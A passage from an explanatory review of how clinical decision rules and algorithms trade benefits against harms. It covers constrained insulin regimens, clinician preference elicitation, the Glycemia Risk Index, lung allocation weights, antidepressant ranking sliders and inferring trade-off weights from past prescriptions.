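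This scoring may partly explain why sicker patients had fewer alternatives. Tang and colleagues attribute the pattern to treatment mattering more for sicker patients. In some states, the software rated very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to doing nothing. The records may be misleading here, since doctors give the highest doses mainly to the sickest patients. The scoring casts doubt on Tang and colleagues' suggestion that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference, because the rule offers alternatives only when estimated survival exceeds 50%.

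### Maximising benefit under a limit on harm

A risk-constrained treatment rule puts a limit, t, on the average harm:

maximise average benefit, subject to average harm ≤ t

The usual way to solve this problem introduces a multiplier, λ. For each patient, the rule picks the treatment with the highest value of

benefit − λ × harm

and the software raises λ until average harm meets the limit. This is a weighted sum, in which λ is the exchange rate between benefit and harm.

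In an invented example, a clinic can give patients with diabetes a mild or a strong insulin regimen. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months. The three groups are equally large, and everyone on the mild regimen has two episodes of low blood glucose a year.

| Patient group | Extra HbA1c reduction on strong regimen (points) | Extra episodes per year | HbA1c reduction per extra episode |
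|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 |

With a limit of four episodes a year on average, the clinic can give the strong regimen to groups 1 and 2 and to three-quarters of group 3. At this limit, λ is 0.1, which means that avoiding one episode is worth 0.1 points of HbA1c under the rule. With a limit of 2.5 episodes, only group 1 and a quarter of group 2 get the strong regimen, and λ rises to 0.3. An official who lowers the limit from 4 to 2.5 therefore triples the value placed on avoiding an episode, perhaps without knowing it. Reporting λ next to the limit would make this change visible.

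The rule in the example also treats some patients in the same group differently. Patients may object to this, as they might to a random mixture of alert policies. The problem largely disappears if the ratio of benefit to harm varies smoothly across patients, because the rule can then use a cut-off that falls between two patients.

### Insulin treatment with a limit at each stage

Wang, Fu and Zeng developed rules for making a single treatment decision while limiting risk, and applied them to insulin treatment. According to Doubleday (2021), one of their two methods estimates how much each treatment changes a patient's benefit and risk, and derives the rule from those differences. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several decisions, with a separate limit on harm at each stage.

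Their method works backwards from the last decision, like Q-learning. It gives the best rule only if the harm at each stage depends on the most recent treatment and not on earlier ones. This assumption is plausible for episodes of low blood glucose, but not for a drug whose toxicity builds up over several courses.

Liu and colleagues used data from DURABLE, a trial of insulin for type 2 diabetes. Patients started on either long-acting insulin once a day or a mixed insulin twice a day. After 24 weeks, those whose HbA1c was still above 7% moved to a more intensive regimen. The analysis included 1,360 patients, 579 of whom reached this second stage. The table gives median results for patients whose data were held out for testing, including the number of episodes of low blood glucose per four weeks.

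| Limit on episodes, stage 1 | Limit on episodes, stage 2 | HbA1c reduction (points) | Episodes, stage 1 | Episodes, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.60 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.55 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

Without limits, the rule started everyone on the twice-daily mix and moved those who needed more to a different mix three times a day. With the looser limit on stage 1 alone, only 50.7% of patients started on the twice-daily mix. The share fell as starting HbA1c rose, from 62.7% of patients between 7% and 8% to 46.3% of those between 9% and 10%. Liu and colleagues consider this sensible because the twice-daily mix is more intensive and would cause more low-glucose episodes in less healthy patients.

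The results suggest that avoiding an episode means giving up more HbA1c reduction in stage 2 than in stage 1. The looser limit on stage 1 gives up 0.09 points of HbA1c reduction to avoid 0.12 episodes per four weeks, or about 0.8 points per episode. Adding the limit on stage 2 gives up 0.07 points to avoid 0.04 episodes, or about 2 points per episode. These rates are rough, because the results varied by similar amounts when Liu and colleagues divided the patients differently. But if the difference is real, anyone who applies both limits is treating an episode in the second stage as more than twice as bad as one in the first.

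The limit on stage 2 also moved everyone who needed more treatment to basal-bolus therapy, which combines long-acting insulin with doses at meals and usually takes about four injections a day instead of three. The rule is based only on glucose and low-glucose episodes, so it does not account for the burden of the extra injection.

### Harm that an average can hide

A limit on average harm does not protect every patient. In the invented insulin example, the average is four episodes a year, but the patients in group 3 who get the strong regimen have six. The clinic meets its limit because patients in group 1 have only three.

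In the DURABLE analysis, Liu and colleagues took logarithms of the episode counts so that a few extremely large counts would not dominate. This makes the statistics more stable but concentrated harm less visible, because an increase from 10 episodes to 100 counts the same as an increase from 1 to 10.

The clinic could set a separate limit for each group, or limit the share of patients who have more than a certain number of episodes. Liu and colleagues expect their method could handle several limits at each stage, but they have not proved that it would still find the best rule. More limits would also require more data. Even with one limit at each stage, the number of episodes among test patients varied enough that some of the learned rules probably exceeded the limit.

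A limit on harm can also preserve existing practice. Two of the limits that Liu and colleagues tested, 0.948 for the first stage and 0.334 for the second, were the average rates of low-glucose episodes in the trial. These averages are convenient starting points, but they describe how often episodes happened under the trial's treatments and don't measure how many a patient would accept for better glucose control.

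## Asking clinicians for their trade-offs

Someone has to judge where to set a limit on low-glucose episodes, what margin to allow for symptom relief and how heavily to count weight gain. Developers can use averages from a past trial instead, but they more often ask clinicians. Preference elicitation is a structured procedure for finding out how people trade one outcome against another. The same clinician may give different trade-offs under different elicitation procedures.

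### The questions and the numbers they produce

The answers in the table are invented.

| Method | What the respondent does | Example answer | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Compares living in a health state with a gamble between full health and immediate death | Equally good when the chance of full health is 90% | Value of the state: 0.90 |
| Time trade-off | Compares ten years in a health state with fewer years in full health | Equally good at eight years | Value of the state: 0.80 |
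| Discrete choice experiment | Picks one of two described treatments, many times over | Drug 1, drug 2, drug 2 and so on | Weights that best explain the choices |
| Swing weighting | Imagines every aim at its worst level, gives 100 points to the most valuable improvement and scores the others against it | Sensitivity 100, visits 50 | Weights: 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Compares the importance of two aims at a time | Urgency is three times as important as survival | Weights: 0.75 and 0.25 |
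| Ranking of cases | Puts patients in order from best to worst | Patient 4, patient 1, patient 3 | Weights that best reproduce the order |

The standard gamble and the time trade-off place health states on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), and these values are the utilities in a threshold calculation. People who dislike risk accept only a small chance of death in the gamble, so it usually gives higher values than the time trade-off. Suppose a treatment's side effect puts a healthy person in the state described in the table, and treating a sick person gains 0.9. The harm is 0.10 by the standard gamble and 0.20 by the time trade-off, which gives threshold probabilities of 10% and 18%.

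In a discrete choice experiment, the analyst infers respondents' trade-offs from the options they choose, without asking them for a number. The analyst assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features and finds the weights that make the choices most likely. If an extra percentage point of remission raises a drug's value by 0.06 and an extra point of weight-gain risk lowers it by 0.02, respondents would accept three points of risk for one of remission.

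In *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring*, Powers, McGree and colleagues (2023) used a related method at an Australian hospital. Clinicians saw two hypothetical patients who differed on two criteria and chose which should have surgery first. The software picked each new pair based on the earlier answers, and clinicians needed about 17 choices for each of ten types of operation. Powers and colleagues leave the resulting weights off the form that clinicians fill in, so that nobody can tick boxes just to move a patient up the list, but this also prevents clinicians from spotting weights they would dispute.

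Swing weights only make sense together with the range of each aim. Suppose a ward team gives a weight of 100 to raising an alert's sensitivity from 60% to 90%, and 50 to cutting follow-up visits from 300 to 100 per 1,000 patients. Each percentage point of sensitivity then has a weight of 100/30, or about 3.3, and each avoided visit has a weight of 50/200, or 0.25. The team is therefore willing to add about 13 visits per 1,000 patients for each extra percentage point of sensitivity.

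The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) often leaves out ranges. Respondents rate how much more important one aim is than another on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). With three or more aims, their answers can contradict each other. Someone might rate A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, but A only four times as important as C. The method then calculates compromise weights (here about 63%, 24% and 14%) and a measure of how inconsistent the answers were.

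### Ranking glucose traces

Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that records their glucose every few minutes. The standard report summarises two weeks of readings in seven measures, and a treatment change that improves one may worsen another. In *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 330 experienced clinicians to judge whole reports rather than each measure separately.

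They used 14-day traces from 225 adults on insulin. Clinicians ranked the traces in sets of five, with no instructions about what to look for, and each trace received 22 rankings. Klonoff and colleagues sorted the traces by average rank and gave each a percentile, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst. Regression then found the weights that best reproduced these percentiles:

GRI = 3.0 × (very low + 0.8 × low) + 1.6 × (very high + 0.5 × high)

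Each term is a percentage of time. "Very low" means below 54 mg/dL, "low" 54 to 69, "high" 181 to 250, and "very high" above 250. A patient who spends 1% of the time very low, 3% low, 5% very high and 20% high has an index of 3.0 × 3.4 + 1.6 × 15 = 34.2. Results above 100 count as 100.

Each percentage point of time spent very low (below 54 mg/dL) adds 3.0 to the index, and each point spent moderately high (181 to 250 mg/dL) adds 0.8, so very low time counts 3.75 times as much. A percentage point of a day is about 14 minutes. The clinicians' rankings therefore imply that 14 minutes of very low glucose is as bad as 54 minutes of moderately high glucose, although nobody asked them for that ratio.

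The index accounts for 90% of the variation in the clinicians' percentiles, compared with 82% for the usual single measure, the share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Among patients who spent about half their time in that range, the percentiles ran from 44 to 97. The usual measure does not show whether readings were too high or too low the rest of the time, or by how much.

Combining the two problems in one number also hides how much each contributes. Two patients in the study had almost the same index, 76 and 75. One was never low but spent only 31% of the time in range, while the other was in range 55% of the time and low or very low for 15%. The first probably needs more insulin and the second needs fewer lows, so a doctor who saw only the index would not know which way to adjust treatment. Klonoff and colleagues recommend displaying the low and high components separately.

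A score of 34 on the index means roughly that clinicians would rank the trace better than two-thirds of those in the study. Despite its name, the index does not measure the risk of any event. Klonoff and colleagues say the study's most important limitation is that it relied on clinicians' rankings instead of patients' later outcomes. They add that other clinicians might have ranked the traces differently.

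There is still little evidence on outcomes. Zhao, Heng and colleagues (2025) found in *Association between glycemia risk index and carotid intima-media thickness* that patients with a higher index had thicker artery walls in the neck. But they measured both at about the same time, and their tables contain implausible values. Median kidney function is exactly 14.00 in every group, and the coefficient for the index is identical in three models that adjust for different variables. Williams, Rand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 glucose measures in *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* and noted that many of the newer and composite ones lack a clear relationship to clinical outcomes.

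### Contours for choosing a dose

Early cancer trials look for a dose that works without harming too many patients. Thall and Cook (2004), in *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs*, ask physicians for combinations of efficacy and toxicity probabilities that they consider equally good. The first combination pairs no toxicity with the lowest chance of efficacy they would accept in that case. The second pairs certain efficacy with the highest chance of toxicity they would accept. A third lies in between, and a curve through all three is the target contour.

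Suppose a physician considers three outcomes equally acceptable: 40% efficacy with no toxicity, 64% efficacy with 40% toxicity, and 100% efficacy with 50% toxicity. This physician would accept 40 points of toxicity for the first 24 points of added efficacy, but only 10 more for the next 36. A weighted sum could not represent these preferences, because it applies the same exchange rate between efficacy and toxicity at every level.

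A later version of the method scores each dose by its distance from the ideal of certain efficacy and no toxicity. For this physician, the formula is:

desirability = 1 − √[((1 − efficacy) / 0.6)² + (toxicity / 0.5)²]

The 0.6 is how far efficacy falls short of certainty at the first combination, and the 0.5 is the toxicity limit at the last. The middle combination determines the exponent, which is 2 here. Every point on the target contour scores 0, and the ideal scores 1. The table also gives scores for a second physician, whose contour has the same exponent but who would accept 80% toxicity from a drug that always worked.

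| Dose | Efficacy (%) | Toxicity (%) | Desirability, first physician | Desirability, second physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 70 | 25 | **0.29** | 0.41 |
| High | 85 | 40 | 0.16 | **0.44** |

In a real trial, nobody knows these probabilities in advance. Investigators treat patients in small groups, update the estimates for every dose after each group, and give the next group the most desirable dose. Separate limits rule out any dose that is probably too toxic or too ineffective, and the trial stops if no dose is left. The physicians' answers therefore affect both how participants are treated and which dose the trial recommends. The questions concern probabilities that physicians discuss with patients, so the answers are easier to check than an abstract weight.

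### Points for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. Until 2023 it sorted lung patients into classes by age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital, and ranked them within each class. The ranking score gave a day of expected survival on the waiting list twice the weight of a day of expected survival after a transplant. OPTN wanted to replace the classes with one composite score, so it needed weights for the score's components.

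OPTN ran an analytic hierarchy process (AHP) exercise with its lung committee and fewer than 200 people from the wider transplant community. In October 2020, staff converted the answers into exchange rates, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2020). They compared these with the rates for the old policy, which Stewart, Wood and colleagues had estimated from records of how the system ranked patients in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (2021).

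| What it is worth | Old policy | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less expected survival on the waiting list, in days of survival after a transplant | 2 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| One day less expected survival on the waiting list, in nautical miles | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
| One day more expected survival after a transplant, in nautical miles | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |

Under the old policy, a patient with 100 days to live would get a lung ahead of one with 99 days if they were just over 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The committee's answers raised the distance to 47 miles. One member found the distance rates unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered a discrete choice experiment, which would have included such numbers, but thought it would work less well with patients.

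The committee and the community may also have interpreted "survival" differently, and this may account for the gap between 2.8 and 0.9 as much as different values do. The exercise defined survival after a transplant as survival for one year, which nearly all recipients achieve. Committee members said they would have answered differently about long-term survival, and many community respondents wrote comments about living longer than a year.

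The exercise informed the final weights but did not determine them. According to Valapour, OPTN first settled on 15% for candidate biology (how hard a patient is to match) and 20% for patient access, then asked for further analysis of the other weights. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, presented the proposal to OPTN's board, and the score took effect in March 2023 with these weights:

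- 25% for expected survival on the waiting list, with more points for patients likely to die sooner
- 25% for expected survival after a transplant, now measured over five years
- 15% for candidate biology, divided equally between blood type, immune sensitisation and height
- 25% for patient access, of which 20 points go to patients under 18 and five to people who once donated an organ
- 10% for efficient placement, which covers distance and travel

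The five points for past donors survived even though ten of 15 committee members had voted in an informal poll to remove that priority.

The exchange rates depend on both the weights and how points rise within each aim, which OPTN also had to choose. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, describe a steep scale for urgency. Patients expected to survive a year or more on the waiting list get less than a tenth of the urgency points, while those expected to live only a few days get all of them. A one-day difference in expected survival therefore changes the score far more for a patient near death than for one expected to live for months.

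The first version of the score put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage, and OPTN later adjusted it. These patients can receive only type O lungs, whereas patients of any blood type can receive type O lungs. The 2020 exchange rates may have signaled this problem. Under the old policy, having the same blood type as the donor was worth 288 nautical miles. Under the committee's answers, having type O rather than type AB was worth 1,985 miles, but a mile counted for much less relative to survival. Converted to days of expected survival, the advantage fell from about 240 days to 42. This is only a rough check, because the two blood-type comparisons are not identical and the final weights differed from the committee's answers, but it shows how much an advantage can seem to change with the unit used to report it.

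Two years after the launch, OPTN's monitoring found similar short-term survival after transplants and no clear rise in the sickest patients dying or becoming too ill for surgery. The next problem was efficiency. In October 2025, a federal agency reported that hospitals and organ agencies had increasingly placed lungs outside the official order since the score was introduced, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The score may not have caused this increase, because out-of-order placement had also risen for kidneys, which still used older rules.

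OPTN's board made emergency changes in response. OPTN published revised weights of 23.61% for each kind of survival and 14.17% for candidate biology, each about 5.6% smaller than before. If patient access shrank by the same proportion, efficient placement rose from 10% to 15%. In the 2020 poll, 14 of 16 committee members had put medical urgency ahead of efficiency, and only one had put efficiency first. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, is campaigning to reverse the changes. In its template letter, the foundation objects that the board took points from biologically disadvantaged patients without first asking for public comment and against the unanimous advice of lung experts.

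Allocation rules for other organs have changed more slowly. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports on a similar AHP exercise for kidneys, and Weimer describes proposals for kidneys, pancreases and livers built on the same five goals. None of these proposals had taken effect by mid-2025, and in November 2026 Shin and colleagues still described the move to composite scores as gradual.

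### Sliders for antidepressants

Software can also let each doctor set the weights for each patient. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 doctors, who chose among five antidepressants for three fictional patients. The software showed each drug's chance of remission and its risks of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. The researchers made up these figures, guided by published studies and experts.

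Each physician used three versions. One gave only the probabilities, another ranked the drugs using weights from three senior psychiatrists, and the third let the physician set the weights with sliders.

| Version | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Physicians who said they changed their choice (%) | Recorded changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 3.27 | 54.5 | 26.3 |
| Experts' weights | 3.41 | 36.4 | 15.8 |
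| Physician's own weights | 4.18 | 59.1 | 33.3 |

The physicians liked the sliders. One psychiatrist objected to the experts' weights because weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". But a family doctor preferred the experts' weights and questioned the point of AI if physicians had to set the weights themselves.

The evidence that sliders affect prescribing is much weaker. The software recorded a first choice in only 56 of the 66 sessions, and the reported percentages are consistent with six changes out of 18 with the sliders, five out of 19 with probabilities only and three out of 19 with the experts' weights. The difference of three physicians between the sliders and the experts' weights could easily be chance. A changed prescription also isn't necessarily a better one, and because the patients were fictional, there were no outcomes to check.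 Physicians also reported changing their minds about twice as often as the software recorded.

The statistical test used for the usefulness ratings is meant for three separate groups of people, but the same physicians rated all three versions. A test for repeated ratings would have been appropriate, and might well have confirmed the preference. Some of the researchers work for Aifred Health, a company that develops decision support for depression.

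A slider's meaning depends on which drugs are on the list. Kleinerman and colleagues rescaled each outcome before applying the weights but did not specify how. A common method is to give the worst drug 0 and the best drug 1 for each outcome. The table applies this method to their figures for one fictional patient, using only remission (weighted 40%) and avoiding weight gain (weighted 60%).

| Drug | Remission (%) | Weight gain (%) | Score with all five drugs | Score without mirtazapine |
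|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 46 | 5 | **0.95** | 0.57 |
| Venlafaxine | 44 | 6.5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Escitalopram | 42 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Bupropion | 39 | 1.2 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| Mirtazapine | 41 | 50 | 0.11 | – |

Removing mirtazapine, the lowest-ranked drug, changes the top-ranked drug from sertraline to bupropion. When mirtazapine is included, the weight-gain scale covers 49 percentage points, and one point of remission counts as much as 4.6 points of weight-gain risk. Removing it shrinks the scale to five points, so the same slider settings make a point of remission count as much as half a point of risk.

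Physicians could correct for this by moving the sliders whenever the range changes, but they probably wouldn't move them far enough. In experiments that Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber published in 1993, people adjusted their weights too little when the range of outcomes changed. Fixing both ends of each scale in advance and showing the exchange rate next to the slider would avoid most of the problem.

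### Weights from five hypothetical experts

Washton and Toma (2026), in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, set out to choose among three models that identify people who have misused prescription opioids. They tested the models on 1,937 people from a US survey, 226 of whom had misused these drugs.

| Model | Cases found | False alarms |
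|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, standard threshold | 87 | 119 |
| Decision trees, lower threshold | 116 | 207 |
| RUSBoost, another tree-based method | 108 | 170 |

Washton and Toma combine AUC, sensitivity and specificity into one score, with weights from a swing-weighting exercise. They averaged the answers of five hypothetical experts, including an addiction specialist and a patient advocate, and got weights of 0.28 for AUC, 0.44 for sensitivity and 0.29 for specificity. With these weights, the model with the lower threshold ranked first. Washton and Toma state openly that they wrote the expert profiles and answers to demonstrate the method. Later in the paper, though, they call the weights "empirically elicited" and treat their agreement with a range that they had set themselves as a reason for confidence. They also write that all five profiles fall within that range, although the profiles'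 weights on sensitivity run from 0.29 to 0.61 and the range is 0.40 to 0.55.

The score's arithmetic has a problem that using real experts would not have fixed. The swing-weighting question was about improving each measure from its worst plausible level to its best, a range of 50 percentage points for sensitivity and 28 for specificity, but the score applies the resulting weights to single points. Dividing the weights by these ranges first would give 0.88 for sensitivity and 1.04 for specificity, so a point of specificity should count slightly more than a point of sensitivity, but in the score it counts a third less. Correcting this does not change which model ranks first.

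The score also implies that finding one case is worth about ten false alarms, a rate that does not appear in any of the profiles. Washton and Toma use the average of sensitivity and specificity in place of the AUC, which brings the total weights to 0.58 for sensitivity and 0.43 for specificity. But one point of sensitivity is about two people in this sample, while one point of specificity is 17.

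Their expected-utility analysis favours the standard threshold instead, even in a scenario meant to make a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm. The lower threshold finds 29 more cases and raises 88 more false alarms, or about three per extra case. The standard threshold can have the higher expected utility only if finding a case is worth fewer than about three false alarms, so the utilities cannot imply a rate of ten false alarms per case. The scenario's ratio compares only the two kinds of error, but the right rate is the benefit of finding a case divided by the harm of a false alarm, as in the threshold model, so it also depends on how good the correct results are.

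Asking clinicians directly how many false alarms they would accept per case would have revealed the conflict. If they would accept fewer than 2.4, the standard threshold is best. RUSBoost is best between 2.4 and about 4.6, and the lower threshold is best above that. Washton and Toma put the switch to the lower threshold at about three because they compare it only with the standard threshold, not with RUSBoost.

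### Framing, disagreement and missing aims

The wording of a question can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. In an experiment published in 1982, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues asked 424 physicians, along with patients and students, to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Surgery was more popular in all three groups when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the equivalent chance of dying. Medical training evidently does not prevent this effect. Researchers asking clinicians for their trade-offs can present both versions of a question and check whether the answers agree.

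Some disagreement between experts would remain even if the questions were better worded. Clinicians' thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery ranged from 5% to 40%, which means accepting from 19 unnecessary operations per cancer down to 1.5. The average of such answers may not match any clinician's view. The dermatologists behind the skin cancer reward table settled on one set of numbers by discussion, which produced a usable table but hides how far apart they began. A better approach, from Washton and Toma, is to recalculate the ranking across the whole range of weights. The experts don't need to agree if the same option always comes first, and otherwise the developers can see which disagreement affects the ranking.

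No procedure can give weight to an aim that is missing from its list. The Glycemia Risk Index leaves out injections and night-time alarms, so two insulin plans that produce the same glucose trace get the same score, even if one requires much more work from the patient. In the antidepressant study, one of the fictional patients had high blood pressure, which venlafaxine can make worse. Blood pressure was not among the four outcomes, so physicians had no slider to make the ranking reflect it.

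## Learning trade-offs from past decisions and comparisons

The trade-offs clinicians state can depend on how they are asked, so researchers can instead study the decisions clinicians have made. If clinicians try to do what is best for each patient, their choices reveal how they weigh one outcome against another. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method from computer science, infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour by assuming that the expert is trying to maximise it.

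### Finding the weight that fits the prescriptions

*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (Luckett, Laber and Kosorok, 2017) applies this idea to a choice between two treatments with two outcomes. Its example is bipolar disorder, where an antidepressant may relieve depression but may also trigger mania.

The analyst first fits two models to patient records. One predicts each patient's depression with and without an antidepressant, and the other does the same for mania. The analyst then combines the two outcomes in a weighted sum, with weight w on depression and 1 − w on mania, both scored so that higher is better. For each weight from 0 to 1, the analyst uses the sum to identify the better option for each patient and estimates the probability that clinicians chose it. The analyst keeps the weight that makes the actual prescriptions most probable. The method allows for clinicians'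 mistakes, as long as they approximately follow the best rule.

Suppose there are three groups of 100 patients. An antidepressant improves depression by 4 points in group 1, 2 in group 2 and 1 in group 3, and worsens mania by 1, 2 and 3 points. Clinicians prescribed it to 80, 30 and 20 patients, respectively.

| Weight on depression | Who should get the antidepressant | Prescribing decisions that match (%) |
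|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Nobody | 57 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Group 1 | **77** |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Groups 1 and 2 | 63 |
| Above 0.75 | Everyone | 43 |

The best-fitting weight is between 0.2 and 0.5. The data cannot narrow this range further because every weight in it leads to the same prescriptions.

The method worked well in simulations that satisfied its premise. With 500 simulated patients, a true weight of 0.25 and clinicians who chose correctly 80% of the time, the average estimate was 0.24 and varied little. The method was less reliable when there were fewer patients and clinicians made more mistakes. With 100 patients, a true weight of 0.75 and clinicians who chose correctly 60% of the time, the average estimate was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

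### Antidepressants for bipolar disorder

Luckett and colleagues then used records from STEP-BD, a large US study of bipolar disorder. They used only the part in which clinicians chose the treatments, because randomly assigned treatments don't reflect anyone's priorities. The estimated weight on depression was 0.115, so one point on the mania scale counted as much as 7.7 points on the depression scale.

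The resulting rule recommended antidepressants only for patients under about 69 with no history of substance abuse. Its estimated gain over usual care was 0.1%. The gain rose to 3.1% when the chance of a correct choice could vary between patients, and to 7.1% when the weight could vary too. But each gain was calculated using the weights estimated in the same analysis, so any error in those weights would also make the gain wrong.

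Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021) published a revised analysis under the same title, using more information about each patient, and found gains of 1.8% to 8.3%. The table compares the two versions, including a second analysis that weighed depression against side effects such as tremor and sedation. Where the weight could vary, the table gives the average.

| Depression weighed against | What could vary between patients | Weight on depression, 2017 | Best option chosen, 2017 (%) | Weight on depression, 2021 | Best option chosen, 2021 (%) |
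|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Nothing | 0.115 | 40.3 | 0.039 | 43.1 |
| Mania | Chance of a correct choice | 0.115 | 40.5 | 0.039 | 44.0 |
| Mania | That chance and the weight | 0.173 | 40.5 | 0.334 | 44.8 |
| Side effects | Nothing | 0.798 | 46.0 | 0.601 | 46.2 |
| Side effects | Chance of a correct choice | 0.034 | 48.2 | 0.100 | 47.2 |
| Side effects | That chance and the weight | 0.239 | 46.0 | 0.378 | 48.7 |

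These figures undermine the premise. Clinicians had two options, and in every row they picked the better one less often than a coin toss would have. Taken literally, this means they were working against their own aims. More likely, the outcome models are wrong, or something other than these two outcomes drove the prescriptions.

The search can settle on such a weight because it rewards consistency in either direction. If clinicians' choices match a rule in k of n patients, and the chance of a match is ρ, the probability of the record is:

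ρ^k × (1 − ρ)^(n − k)

This is just as high for 40 matches in 100, with ρ at 0.4, as for 60 matches with ρ at 0.6. In the simplest analysis, the winning weight was 0.115, whose rule matched only 40.3% of prescriptions and was the one clinicians contradicted most consistently. Any weight with a match rate above 59.7% would have beaten it, so no weight matched even 60% of the prescriptions.

The same property can make an estimate jump between the ends of the scale. Suppose clinicians in the invented example ignore the trade-off and prescribe to 40 patients in every group. A weight below 0.2 then matches 60% of decisions and a weight above 0.75 matches 40%, and the two fit equally well. A small change in the model could move the estimate to either end.

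Something similar may have happened in the side-effect analysis. In the 2017 version, letting the chance of a correct choice vary between patients moved the weight on depression from 0.798 to 0.034, with the same patients and prescriptions. A point of depression went from counting as much as about four points on the side-effect scale to counting as much as 0.035 points, a drop of more than a hundredfold. In the later version, the weight fell less, from 0.601 to 0.100, but this still reversed which outcome mattered more.

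The 2021 paper proves that the records can determine the weights under certain technical conditions. A simpler condition is also sufficient by itself, namely that for every patient, clinicians are more likely than not to choose the better option. An average below 50% means that this condition fails for at least some patients, so it no longer guarantees that the weights can be recovered, although they might still be.

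The records may also contain little information about the trade-off. In the 2017 data, antidepressants seemed to reduce depression without changing mania in patients with no history of substance abuse. Patients with such a history seemed to do worse on both outcomes when they took antidepressants. If that is right, the better option within each group is the same at almost any weighting of the two outcomes. A weighting can be inferred from prescriptions only for patients whose two outcomes favor different options.

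A more useful finding, which can be interpreted without a weight, is that every estimated rule had lower average scores than usual care for both depression and mania, or for both depression and side effects. In the simplest 2017 analysis, the average mania score fell only from 0.868 to 0.867. These comparisons still assume that the records include everything that influenced both the prescription and the outcome.

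### Preference, mistake, habit or constraint

Different motives can produce identical prescriptions. A larger study would give more precise estimates but would not solve this problem.

Suppose a drug improves symptoms by 10 points and worsens weight gain by 5. A doctor who counts both outcomes equally should prescribe it, but will not if they wrongly believe that it improves symptoms by only 4 points. Let w be how much symptoms matter to the patient, and 1 − w how much weight gain matters. Software that assumes the doctor knows the true figure will infer from this decision that 10w is less than 5(1 − w), so w must be below one-third, even though the doctor used one-half and was wrong only about the drug.

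The record would look the same if the doctor habitually avoided that drug, or if the patient's insurer refused to pay for it. Software should follow a preference, correct a mistake and drop a constraint once it no longer applies, so it needs to distinguish the three. Luckett and colleagues' method allows for errors, but it has no separate term for a shared false belief or an unaffordable drug, so either can affect the estimated weight.

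In the 2021 analysis of depression and mania, having medical insurance had the largest estimated effect on a patient's trade-off weight, shifting it towards depression, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. If the effect is real, insured patients may care more about depression, or they may just find it easier to get antidepressants.

Telling these explanations apart requires evidence beyond the prescriptions themselves. For example, if prescriptions for a drug jump in the month an insurer starts to cover it, cost was probably limiting them. Zhong and Wang avoid this inference by using patient questionnaires. Their questions offer several answer categories, which gives more precise estimates than yes-or-no questions.

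### Comparing patients' outcomes without scoring them

Another approach uses only judgements about which of two outcomes is better. It arose partly from dissatisfaction with the numbers in a simulated cancer trial by Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009).

The 1,000 virtual patients received chemotherapy once a month for six months. Higher doses shrank the tumour but raised toxicity, and both tumour size and toxicity affected the risk of death. The reward function gave −60 for a death, 15 for a cure, and 5, 0 or −5 for smaller changes in tumour size and toxicity, so four cures offset one death. Q-learning produced a policy with better survival than any of ten fixed doses. The policy also had the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity, although some fixed doses did better on one of the two.

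Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng wrote that they did not know how changing the rewards would affect the recommended treatment. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, objected that the −60 was arbitrary and that any such number would always be open to dispute in medicine. They kept the simulation but replaced the rewards with a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked:

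- If the patient survives one course of treatment and dies under another, survival is better.
- If the patient dies under both, neither course ranks above the other.
- If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it dominates the other on peak toxicity and final tumour size.

When one course has less toxicity and the other a smaller tumour, the method records no preference.

To learn a policy, the software took a patient's state and a pair of doses, simulated ten pairs of treatment courses, and counted how often each dose led to the better result. If one dose did so significantly more often, the comparison became a training example. A model then learned to rank the four possible doses in each state, and the process repeated with the improved policy.

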